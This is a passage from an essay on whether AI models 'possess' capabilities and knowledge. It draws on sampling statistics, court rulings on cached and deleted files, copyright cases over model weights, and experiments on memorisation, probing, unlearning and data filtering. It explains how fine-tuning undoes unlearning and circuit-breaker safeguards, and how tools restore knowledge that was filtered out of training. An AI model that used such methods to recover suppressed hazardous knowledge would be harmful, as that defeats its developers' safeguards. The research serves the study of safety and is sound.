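Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training creates new capabilities or only brings out latent ones. Wang and colleagues say it creates them, while Balasubramanian and colleagues agree with those who think it makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how many attempts to allow. In the five-step example, the untrained model would need about 1,900 attempts for a 99% chance of success, and the trained one about 25. Someone who stops at 128 attempts will probably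 conclude that training created the ability, while someone who allows 2,000 will conclude that it reduced the number of attempts needed.

Whether a model has a capability depends partly on compute. The claim that a model can solve a problem is incomplete without some indication of how many attempts it gets. Models can also use more compute by reasoning for longer. Jo and Wilson note that recent systems can choose to do this on harder questions, and they propose measuring how much compute the systems use alongside their scores.

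The formula assumes that someone can recognise a success. A login page makes this automatic by either letting the agent in or refusing it. If nobody can check the answers, an operator who runs a model with a 1% success rate 500 times gets about five right answers mixed in with about 495 wrong ones. The login page may also lock the account after three wrong passwords, and then a 1% chance per guess adds up to only about 3%.

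The formula also applies to one problem at a time, so a model's average score on a benchmark isn't enough to predict how much extra attempts would help. A model that averages 1% on a hundred problems might have a 1% chance of solving each one, and then a hundred attempts at each would solve about 63 of them. Or it might always solve one problem and never solve the rest, and then extra attempts would solve no more.

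Finally, many attempts can make up for a complete lack of skill. A program that guesses four-digit codes at random will open a lock with 99% probability within about 46,000 guesses, if nothing limits the guessing. Does it have the ability to open the lock? *Ability and Possibility*, a philosophical article, traces many of the problems with one classical theory of ability to its accepting even accidental success as proof. Similarly, someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so only in a thin sense, because she had no control over the result. But the lock's owner has little reason to care about this distinction, because what matters to her is whether the program and its compute together can get the door open.

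### A thing or a fact?

It is natural to talk about capabilities as objects that a model contains, and Balasubramanian and colleagues offer some evidence for doing so. They ran the same prompts through two versions of a model, one that had a skill and one in which it was weak or absent, and recorded the difference in internal activity. They then adapted that difference to another model and added it while that model was running. Adding a step-by-step reasoning pattern from a larger model raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 8.0% to 20.1% without further training. The developer's own fine-tuned version of the smaller model scored 18.2%, even when prompted to reason step by step.

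Balasubramanian and colleagues transferred a pattern of activity from one model to another, and the transfer worked better when the receiving model had already learned more of the relevant ability from its original training. The pattern seems to trigger the skill more than supply it, and it can't solve equations by itself. Their formal definition of a capability is also based on performance and doesn't include internal patterns.

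On the other view, a capability is a fact about what a model would do. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a consistent pattern of behaviour across groups of similar test cases. Some philosophers hold a similar view of people's abilities. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) discuss the proposal that an ability is a disposition to succeed when one tries, much as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. They find that it shares some of the problems of the older conditional analysis. The comparison with fragility still helps, because a glass is fragile due to something in its structure, and a person who possesses the glass doesn't possess its fragility as a second item.

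The second view seems closer to the truth. Legal possession applies to things, and the weights and a file containing a pattern of activity are both things that somebody can hold, copy or delete. The capability is a fact about what the weights would do under certain conditions, so legal possession does not apply to it.

This affects how anyone could limit a capability. An operator who raises an agent's budget from 100 attempts to 500 may turn a 63% chance of success into a near certainty without adding a file, a tool or a password. An inventory of the agent's software would show no change, although a record of its compute would. An operator can also reduce what the agent can do by cutting the number of attempts or taking away a tool, without changing the weights. But the general ability remains in the weights, and anyone who runs them with a bigger budget can use it.

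An inspector can look for a file, but to find a capability she has to run tests, and a failed test may only mean that the model wasn't trying, that she used the wrong prompt, or that she was unlucky. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts and she runs 128, there is a 28% chance that she sees no successes.

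## What courts have ruled about deleted, hidden and learned data

Forensic software can find files on a disk that the disk's owner could not open and did not know existed. Courts have had to decide whether the owner possesses such files, mostly in prosecutions over illegal images of children. Their rulings are probably the closest thing in law to a rule about knowledge that a model has stored but that nobody can easily extract. Models also raise the question, which disks did not, of whether they contain the data at all.

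### Files the owner did not know about

A web browser automatically keeps copies of the pages it displays in a folder called the cache, so that they load faster next time. Many people don't know the folder exists. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), an English court quashed a conviction for possessing images in a hidden cache, because prosecutors had to prove some knowledge that the images existed and the defendant was unaware of the cache. The court compared the case to a hold-all with a gun in it. A man can be guilty without knowing about the gun, but only if he knows he has the bag.

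The prosecution also argued that the browser's automatic copying amounted to "making" the images, which is a more serious offence. Lord Justice Simon Brown disagreed, reasoning that if unintentional copying counted as making, the facts that proved the lesser offence would also prove the more serious one.

American courts have reached similar results. The FBI found at least 15,120 illegal images on John Kuchinski's computer. He accepted responsibility for the 110 that were in his downloads and recycle bin. The rest were in the browser's cache or among files the browser had deleted from it to make room. The number mattered because the sentencing guidelines added two levels of seriousness for 110 images and five for more than 600. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Kuchinski* (2006), Judge Fernandez held that the trial judge should not have counted the cached images. He wrote that counting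 them would turn "abysmal ignorance into knowledge", because there was no evidence that Kuchinski was a sophisticated user, had tried to open the cache or knew about it.

A few months earlier, the same court, the Ninth Circuit, had upheld a conviction for cached images in *United States v. Romm* (2006). Romm had looked for illegal images online, enlarged some of them and, by his own account, deleted them after about five minutes. He argued that he had only viewed them. Judge Bea replied that while the images were on the screen and in the cache, Romm could have copied, printed or emailed them. Bea also said that a defendant must at least know that the images are stored on something he possesses, and Romm conceded on appeal that he had acted knowingly.

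The operating system protected the cache and warned users away from it, as Romm's lawyers pointed out, but this did not prevent possession. A user could get past the warning with a few clicks, and the statute covered data "capable of conversion into a visual image", whether or not anyone could view it immediately.

### Files the owner could no longer reach

When a user deletes a file, the operating system usually just marks its space as free, and the contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. Moving a file to the recycle bin doesn't even free the space, and anyone can move the file back. Once the user empties the bin, ordinary software no longer shows the file, and recovering it takes forensic software and some skill.

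In *Regina v Porter* (2006), the English Court of Appeal held that a defendant did not possess images he had deleted and could not recover without specialised software, which he did not have. The judges reasoned that he had put each image "beyond his reach", like someone who destroys a printed photograph. Possessing the hard disk did not give him possession of everything an expert could extract from it.

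The Court of Appeal applied this rule two years later to Christopher Rowe, according to the Law Gazette's *R v Christopher Rowe*. Police had taken a computer and 20 floppy disks from his bedroom in his parents' house. Most of the illegal files on them had been deleted. The experts at his trial agreed that he would have needed specialist software to open the deleted files, and he did not appear to have any. The experts could not prove that anyone had ever viewed those files. The court quashed the counts about deleted files because Rowe no longer had custody or control of the images. It also quashed the remaining counts, because a jury that had seen only the few undeleted files, which nobody had opened for years before the date in the charge, might have doubted his guilt.

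Deletion does not guarantee an acquittal. In 2009, the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which sends possible miscarriages of justice back to the appeal court, referred a similar conviction. According to the CCRC's *Mr CV*, the images were in the unallocated part of a hard drive, and the trial judge had not told the jury why deletion mattered. The Court of Appeal still upheld the conviction.

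In *United States v. Flyer* (2011), the Ninth Circuit distinguished past possession from present possession. Andrew Flyer had admitted downloading illegal images, and agents found some on CDs in his bedroom. But one count charged him with possessing, on or about the day of the search, images that were only in the unallocated space of a computer. The government conceded that it had no evidence that Flyer knew those images were still there or had the software to see them. It argued that deleting them showed he had once controlled them. The court reversed the conviction on that count. Someone who deletes a file may well have possessed it at the time, but that doesn't mean he still possesses it years later, when he can't get it back.

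### Whose knowledge and whose skill

When several people use one machine, prosecutors also have to show which of them knew about the data and could reach it. In *United States v. Moreland* (2011), the Fifth Circuit reversed the conviction of Keith Moreland, who shared two home computers with his wife and father. A police officer had recovered 112 images, most from deleted space. Browsing records showed that somebody had visited suspicious websites shortly before or after checking email or playing dominoes on Keith's account. But all three adults could use that account, the father often used the computers late at night, and the police never interviewed him before he died. The court concluded that no reasonable jury could be sure that Keith knew about the images or could access them.

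The same difficulty could arise with AI agents that share a login. A log might show that their account opened a file, but not which agent opened it or whether any of the others could find it again.

A person may also see data on a machine without being able to reach the stored copy. In 2008, the highest appeals court for the US armed forces ruled on the case of a customer who had viewed illegal images in an internet café. The café's computer cached the images, but the customer could not open its hard drive or save anything to a portable device. The court held that he did not possess the images, and the Ninth Circuit relied on that decision in Flyer's case.

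These decisions depend on whether, at a particular time, a person knew the data was there and could retrieve it with the tools and skill he had. So an expert can possess data on a disk while a novice with the same disk does not. Suppose a forensic examiner and her brother share a computer, and both know it still contains a customer list they deleted last year. She has recovery software that she uses at work, so she can get the list back, but he doesn't know how. If she teaches him, he gains control of the list even though the disk hasn't changed.

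The test is less clear about tools that someone could easily get. In Porter's case the court asked whether the software was available to him, and in Flyer's whether he had it. Neither question settles whether a competent user possesses deleted files if he could download a free recovery program in five minutes. Counting everything a person could obtain with enough effort would make the limit on possession almost meaningless, but ignoring a free download seems too generous to the user.

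Lawmakers can avoid some of these problems by regulating access directly. The Fifth Circuit noted that the federal statute covered knowing possession when Moreland was charged, and that Congress amended it in 2008 to cover knowingly accessing the images with intent to view them. Under the amended statute, prosecutors can charge someone like the café customer without proving that he controlled a stored copy.

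### Knowledge that only further training brings out

No court appears to have applied the retrievability test to a model's weights, so applying it to them is an inference. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop giving out the recipe for a banned pesticide. Ordinary prompts no longer produce the recipe, but a few hours of further training would bring it back. This raises the question of who, if anyone, has the recipe.

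The developer has the weights, the training software, the chips and the engineers. If it also knows that the recipe survived, it resembles an expert who deletes a file but keeps the recovery program. A small company that downloads the weights but doesn't know how to train a model is closer to Porter. Someone who can only chat with the model through a website is closer to the customer in the internet café, because he cannot access the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, whether each person who downloads them has the recipe depends on their skill and equipment.

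The AI system itself cannot legally possess the recipe, because it isn't a person, but an engineer can still ask whether it could retrieve the recipe. An agent that can run its model but not retrain it could not, at least by this route. If the operator gave it a copy of the weights, a training program and enough rented compute, it might be able to, even though nobody had added any chemistry to the weights.

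A program that recovers deleted files gives back what was on the disk, whereas training a model to bring out latent knowledge also adds information to it. If the training examples include the pesticide recipe, the model may have learned it again. If they contain only ordinary conversations and the recipe comes back anyway, it's much more likely that the recipe was still in the weights. The amount of compute needed is also a clue, as Harding and Sharadin suggest, but it doesn't mark a sharp boundary.

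The second difference is that a man who deletes a file usually knows what he deleted, while a developer may never have known that its model learned the recipe. The developer's legal position would then depend on whether it had reason to suspect this, as in the cases on mistake and wilful blindness.

The retrievability test may also be too narrow for a resource cap. The English courts were deciding whether to punish people for what they controlled at a given time, so it made sense to ask what tools they had then. A cap on what a system can "obtain" also has to cover what it could acquire later. An agent's current lack of chips is little reassurance if it has a budget and can rent some the same day.

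### The Getty judgment

In the deleted-file cases, courts assumed the images were on the disk because an expert had recovered them. Whether a model's weights contain the works it was trained on is much more controversial, and courts have addressed that question mainly in copyright disputes.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for training the model on millions of Getty's pictures. By the end of the trial in London, Getty had dropped its claims about the copying. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability did not deny copying the images during training, but its witnesses gave fairly convincing evidence that the training took place on servers outside the UK. Getty said it dropped its claim about the model's outputs because Stability had agreed to block the relevant prompts.

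The remaining copyright claim was about the finished model. UK law prohibits importing, possessing or dealing in an "article" that is an "infringing copy" of a work, if the defendant knows or has reason to believe that it is one. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith had to decide whether a file of weights could be an article, and whether it was an infringing copy. *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) explains that she agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible, so software is not exempt. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy.

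Getty relied on a section of the UK copyright act that treats an article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, according to a summary by the legal publisher Chambers. Making Stable Diffusion had involved copying Getty's pictures, so Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy from the moment it existed, whatever it contained. Smith called this "entirely misconceived", in a passage that the law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes. She accepted that exposure to the pictures had changed the weights, but said that the finished model did not store any of them and that the weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

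Her reasoning resembles how most people would judge a cook who learned from illegally photocopied recipes. The photocopies infringe copyright, but using them does not make the cook's meal a copy of the cookbook.

The law firm Paul Weiss notes that both sides had agreed that the model's weights did not store visual information from the training data. Smith's finding that the model stored no pictures therefore did not resolve a dispute about how the weights work, and it is weak evidence about what models in general contain. Smith also found that some of the model's outputs infringed Getty's trade marks because they showed Getty or iStock watermarks. Stable Diffusion had evidently learned to draw something very like the watermarks, although nobody at the trial claimed that it stored the photographs that carried them.

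Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025. *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* (Tobitt, 2025) reported that the judge who granted it said the point of law had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The law firm Mills & Reeve expected the appeal to address whether an infringing copy has to be an actual copy, and whether Smith was right that Stable Diffusion contained none. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026, and Pinsent Masons previewed the hearing in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. No judgment seems to have followed by 23 November, when Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still referred to "the current appeal".

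### The Munich judgments

A week after Smith's judgment, a German court decided that weights can contain copies. GEMA, which manages the rights of German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine popular songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics to train GPT-4 and GPT-4o. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, GEMA said the lyrics were stored in the models' weights. OpenAI said the models held only statistical patterns, and that users caused any copying with their prompts.

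The Munich Regional Court concluded from ChatGPT's output that the models had memorised song lyrics. A question as simple as "What are the lyrics to" a named song could lead ChatGPT to reproduce large parts of the text almost exactly, and the lyrics were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. The court also concluded that fixing a text as numerical probabilities still counts as copying it. GEMA did not have to identify the particular weights that held each song.

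Coincidence is a very poor explanation, as a simple calculation shows. The probability that a language model produces a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Suppose a model that had never seen a song gave each correct next word a 10% chance. Its probability of producing fifty correct words in a row would be 0.1^50, or one in 10^50. If training on the song raised the chance for each word to 99%, the probability would be 0.99^50, or about 60%. A short question doesn't contain the fifty words, so nearly all the information about them must come from the model's weights.

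OpenAI appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the court misunderstood the technology, because models do not store retrievable copies of training data. The appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to the music site laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026).

By then the Munich court had also ruled against Suno, which runs a music generator. On 31 July 2026 it upheld most of GEMA's claims against the company. In its press release, republished by the German software company DATEV, the court is more explicit about storage. It distinguishes between a model that has only extracted information from its training data and one whose parameters have also taken over the content. The court placed Suno's models in the second group and found that six songs, among them "Rasputin" and "Forever Young", were "reproducibly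 contained" in them.

The evidence against Suno was less direct than in the OpenAI case. GEMA had entered each song's full lyrics, its title and the style of music it wanted, and Suno argued that such detailed prompts had steered the model towards the originals. But the dispute was about the music, not the lyrics, and the court held that the melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement had come from the model because the prompts gave none of them. It also held Suno, not the users, responsible for the outputs, because Suno had chosen the training data and was responsible for the model's architecture. This judgment is not final either.

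Responsibility for a model's outputs doesn't have to depend on what its weights contain. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for copyright-infringing responses from its Gemini models. A court could accept that suggestion without deciding whether Gemini's weights store any news articles.

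### How deep the disagreement goes

Much of the apparent conflict between the London and Munich rulings comes from differences in the evidence. The parties in London agreed that the weights stored no pictures, whereas GEMA argued in Munich that the weights did store the works at issue and had near-exact outputs to support its case.

The models and the works were different too. Stable Diffusion was trained on millions of photographs, many of which may have appeared only a few times in its training data. The lyrics of a famous song appear on many web pages, so a language model is probably trained on them repeatedly. Both courts could be right about the works in front of them. Even a single model can memorise a hit song and retain nothing recognisable of an obscure one, so whether a model stores its training data depends on which work is in question.

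The statutes also explain part of the difference. Under German law, the question was whether OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics, while the surviving claim in London depended on what counts as an infringing copy. But UK law also treats storing a work electronically as copying. According to Wilkins, a model would be an infringing copy under Smith's approach if it had ever contained a copy, even a temporary one. So an English claimant who could show what GEMA showed would have an argument that Getty did not.

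Smith and the Munich judges would probably still disagree in part even on identical facts. Smith describes weights as patterns and features, which implies a contrast with stored works. The Munich judges reject that contrast for memorised works because they consider patterns that reliably regenerate a song to be one way of storing it. Cooper, a computer scientist, and Grimmelmann, a law professor, defend a similar position in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024). They say that a model has memorised a work when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that work. On their account, the copying happens during training, and a later output is evidence that the copy was already in the model.

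Their position seems right for the clearest cases. A compressed music file also looks like meaningless numbers until a program decodes it, but no one doubts that it contains the song. The comparison is weaker when the user has to supply half of a text to get the other half, or try thousands of prompts. At some point the user begins to look like a co-author of the output. The judges didn't have to decide where that point is in either Munich judgment, because GEMA's prompts were simple.

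Getty could win its appeal without the court deciding what a model's weights contain. If the Court of Appeal decides that an infringing copy need not be an actual copy, importing a model could be unlawful because of how its developer made it.

### Personal data in the weights

Data-protection authorities have had the same argument about personal data instead of songs. EU law gives individuals rights over their personal data, including a right to have it erased in some circumstances. If a model's weights contain someone's date of birth, those rights might apply to the weights. Developers would find that difficult to comply with, because they can't delete one fact from the weights as they would delete a row from a spreadsheet.

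Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), that the weights of a language model do not contain personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and keeps statistical relations between them, which the commissioner did not regard as information about an identifiable person. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself.

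The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, did not accept this as a general rule. In *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024, it said that authorities have to examine each model trained on personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract the data directly from it, or obtain it through queries, is insignificant. In judging this, authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

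Like the English rule on deleted files, the board's approach depends on how hard the data is to extract, but the two differ over whose abilities count. The court in *Porter* considered what the defendant could do, since it was deciding whether to punish him. The board also considers what strangers could do, since a leaked medical history harms the patient even if the developer couldn't have extracted it. The same weights could therefore hold personal data under EU law even if their holder lacked the skill to extract it and so would not possess it under *Porter*.

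For a resource cap, the board's version seems more useful if the concern is that the weights will be stolen or published, and the English version if the concern is what one system can do in its present setting. The two versions could give very different results for a model whose developer has suppressed dangerous knowledge but not removed it.

### Containing a copy and possessing it

Even if the Munich court is right that GPT-4's weights contain the words of "Über den Wolken", it does not follow that GPT-4 possesses them. Porter's hard disk contained images, but the legal question was whether Porter possessed them. The weights contain the lyrics in the same sense that the disk contained images or a songbook contains songs, so the candidates for legal possession are the people and companies that hold the weights.

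The Munich judgments are consistent with this. GEMA sued the companies, and the court ordered them to stop. German copyright law did not require the court to ask whether the models knew what they contained or intended to control it. The judgments also did not depend on whether anyone at OpenAI had meant to store the lyrics. In *Atkins*, by contrast, the English court refused to treat a browser's unintended copying as a crime. A finding that a company has copied a work under copyright law is therefore poor evidence that it knowingly possesses the copy under criminal law.

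What a deployed system can produce may differ from what its weights contain. One system might have the lyrics in its weights but block them with a filter, while another has none in its weights but can find them with a web search. In a test of retrieval, only the system with web search would produce the lyrics, but inspecting the weights might reveal them only in the filtered system.

The copyright cases also offer little guidance on knowledge in the ordinary sense, because copyright protects the particular words of a chemistry textbook but not the chemistry. If a model could explain every reaction in the book without reproducing any of its paragraphs, a court in London or Munich would probably find that the model contained no copy of the book, but its operator would still have good reason to care about what it had learned.

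## Experiments on what a model has stored and what it can report

The judges in London and Munich had only what the parties agreed on or could show from a few outputs. Researchers who have a model's weights can test far more systematically what those weights store. They can also ask the model about itself and compare its answers with its behaviour. This is about as close as anyone can come to testing a machine for the knowledge that criminal courts require.

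### Books stored word for word

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. Half of the 200 were a random sample, and the researchers picked the rest, which included popular novels, obscure titles and books by authors who had sued Meta.

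They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, with a new passage starting about every ten characters. For each passage, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability p that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They calculated p by multiplying the probabilities that the model gave to the 50 correct tokens, so they did not have to generate any text.

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it may sound, because to reach it a model has to give the correct token a probability of about 87% on average, fifty times in a row.

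The table shows how much of two novels fell within passages above three higher thresholds. Meta made the Llama models, the research group EleutherAI made Pythia, and the number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Novel | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
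| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At a threshold of 50%, someone who prompts the model twice can expect to get the exact text once. More than 40% of the Harry Potter novel met that standard in Llama 3.1 70B. But the same model had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages that the researchers took at random from all of Books3. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books.

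The researchers then tried to extract the whole Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B. They entered "Mr. and Mrs. D", the beginning of the book's first line, and had a program repeatedly pick a highly probable continuation. After the first 3,000 tokens, the prompt consisted entirely of text the model had generated. The program took about 100 lines of standard code, and its only help to the model was to supply the next chapter heading at the ends of chapters, to keep the model from finishing early. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

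Cooper and colleagues checked whether a model could produce such passages by chance, just because it writes fluent English, by running the same test on books that the models could not have memorised. For a novel published in 2025, after Meta had trained the Llama models, only the copyright notice and popular quotations counted as memorised. No other passage came within a factor of a trillion of the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It had memorised four short stretches, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which it had presumably learned elsewhere. So a positive result is very good evidence that the weights store a text, but it doesn't prove that the developer trained on a particular book.

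A negative result is much less informative, because a longer prompt may extract text that a shorter one does not. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The 0.1% threshold is also stricter than necessary, so they describe their figures as a lower bound.

The experiment also shows that a book stored in a model is not always easy to retrieve. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can retrieve the Harry Potter novel with very little skill. For most other memorised books, the method works only for someone who already has the book, since half of it has to go into the prompts. Under the English rule on deleted files, a person who downloads the model probably has the Harry Potter novel at his disposal, but it is doubtful whether he has *Beloved*.

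### Facts that a model never states

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model stores but fails to state. They put about 1,700 questions to three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. Each question had a single, hard-to-guess answer, such as the name of someone's spouse or the author of a book.

For every question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it wasn't among them. Then they ranked the answers in several ways. One ranking used the probability that the model would generate each answer, and another used the probability that it would call the answer true when asked. A third used a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's internal activity while the model processes a question and a possible answer. They trained the probe on other questions so that it could not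 learn the test answers. For each ranking, they measured knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer ranked higher.

One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs to rank. Ranking by probability of generation got three pairs right, ranking by whether the model called each answer true got five, and the probe got all eight. The information that separates the bus from the engine was therefore apparently somewhere in the model.

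Across the three models, the probe's rankings revealed an average of 40% more knowledge than the best ranking based on what the model would output. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions (7.2% under a stricter definition), the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This is a problem for the idea that enough attempts will reveal what a model can do. By sampling 1,000 answers and having the probe choose among them, Gekhman and colleagues raised the models' average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when they added the correct answer wherever it was missing, but only someone who already knew the answer could do that. Most of the hidden knowledge was therefore of no practical use to someone with a question, even with the weights and a probe.

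The experiment shows recognition rather than recall. A witness may pick the right man out of a line-up without being able to describe him, and it would be misleading to say simply that she knows or doesn't know what he looks like. A ranking can also be right by luck, especially when the model has produced few different wrong answers, so 9% may be too high. But luck would not explain why the probe did better for all three models and all four kinds of question. We don't know whether much larger models have the same gaps, because the method was too expensive to try on them.

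### Removing knowledge after training

Developers sometimes try to make a trained model forget something, which researchers call unlearning. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning methods for agents, divides the methods into those that change the model's weights and those that intervene while the model is running, for instance by filtering its output. Intervening at run time leaves the weights unchanged, so the knowledge may still be there. The methods that change the weights rest on the assumption that a model has lost the knowledge if it can no longer answer test questions.

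An experiment from 2024 had already cast doubt on that assumption. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, started with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a developer has really removed that fact, then the weights should look no different from how they would have looked if the year had been 1949. In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights and U the unlearning method. Removal is complete if

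I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. When it is zero, someone who studies the weights learns nothing about the answer.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They collected facts that can't be inferred from each other, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. The retraining could not teach the model the answers to the test, so if its score recovered, the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

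The score recovered in experiments with three unlearning methods, run mainly on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using versions that did little damage to the model's other knowledge. After retraining, the models scored at least 88% as high as the original model did after the same retraining, so most of the knowledge had still been in the weights. The 88% figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because the test was multiple-choice and a guesser gets some answers right. For example, if the original model scored 80% on questions with four choices and the retrained one scored 70.4%, which is 88% as high, then about 83% of the knowledge had returned after subtracting the 25% that guessing would earn.

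The results were different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays in a short extra round of training and then applied unlearning. For two of the three methods, the retrained model's score was less than 35% of the original's, not far above guessing. They suspect that knowledge added late is superficial and easier to erase. Testing an unlearning method on newly taught facts may therefore make developers too optimistic about how well it removes facts from the original training.

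*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar weakness in circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the internal activity that harmful prompts produce. Further training on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, quickly undid the method's effect, even though the training had nothing to do with the suppressed subject. According to the paper's review of earlier research, further training could consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps, each a small update to the weights. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore restore suppressed knowledge unintentionally.

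### Leaving the material out

In their main experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning about areas of biology that could be misused. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text, and measured the models' knowledge with harmless questions on related topics.

The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version sent flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, which let harmless ones back in. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the models trained on filtered data did about as well on tests of general knowledge as the one trained on unfiltered data.

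The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the excluded subject by training them on scientific text about it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained resistant to this training, and their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models with protections added only after training. Ordinary training on Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores on the excluded subject.

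This is strong evidence that knowledge a model never learned is harder to bring out than knowledge someone has suppressed, but it doesn't show that the ignorance is permanent. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very many. They think getting good training text may be a bigger obstacle than compute, since the text and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to create.

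Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46% on the standard set of multiple-choice questions. The researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50%, so its score was weak evidence that it knew any biology. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and they also used a version in which the model scores each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

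The models tested were small and weaker than others of their size, so the results may not carry over to large models. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into producing toxic text than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the difference arises because precise scientific facts come from a few documents, while rudeness does not depend on any particular one.

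### What a prompt can put back

The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Leaving out the biology had not affected their ability to find answers in a passage.

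A limit on stored knowledge is therefore incomplete without a limit on tools. If an operator runs a filtered model as an agent with a web browser, the agent can open a page about the excluded subject. The page's text then becomes part of the prompt, and the model can use it almost as if it had learned it. The same is true of documents that users upload and notes that the agent has saved in its memory. An inspector who examined only the weights would find the knowledge missing, although the deployed system could answer questions about the subject.

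O'Brien and colleagues reply that if information is easy to find online, a person could look it up without the model, so the model adds little. This seems right for a single fact, but it is less reassuring for an agent that can collect material from hundreds of pages and act on it while nobody is watching. The experiment did not test such an agent.

The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could leave a sensitive subject out of its model, store the information in a separate database, and open the database only to users it trusts. It could then log each request and withdraw access from anyone who abuses it. It could do neither if the information were in weights that users had downloaded.

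Circuit breaking was weak against retraining, but it made models worse at answering questions on the suppressed subject even with the abstract in the prompt. It worked best when combined with filtering. No combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

### Can a model predict its own success?

To possess something knowingly, one must have it and know that one has it. A model's nearest equivalent to that knowledge is an accurate report about itself. One way to test for this is to ask the model, before it attempts a task, how likely it is to succeed.

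*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, but most could predict better than chance which tasks they would complete. For example, a model might expect to succeed at 90% of one group of tasks and 70% of another, but actually succeed at 60% and 40%. Its forecasts are far too high, but it ranks the two groups correctly.

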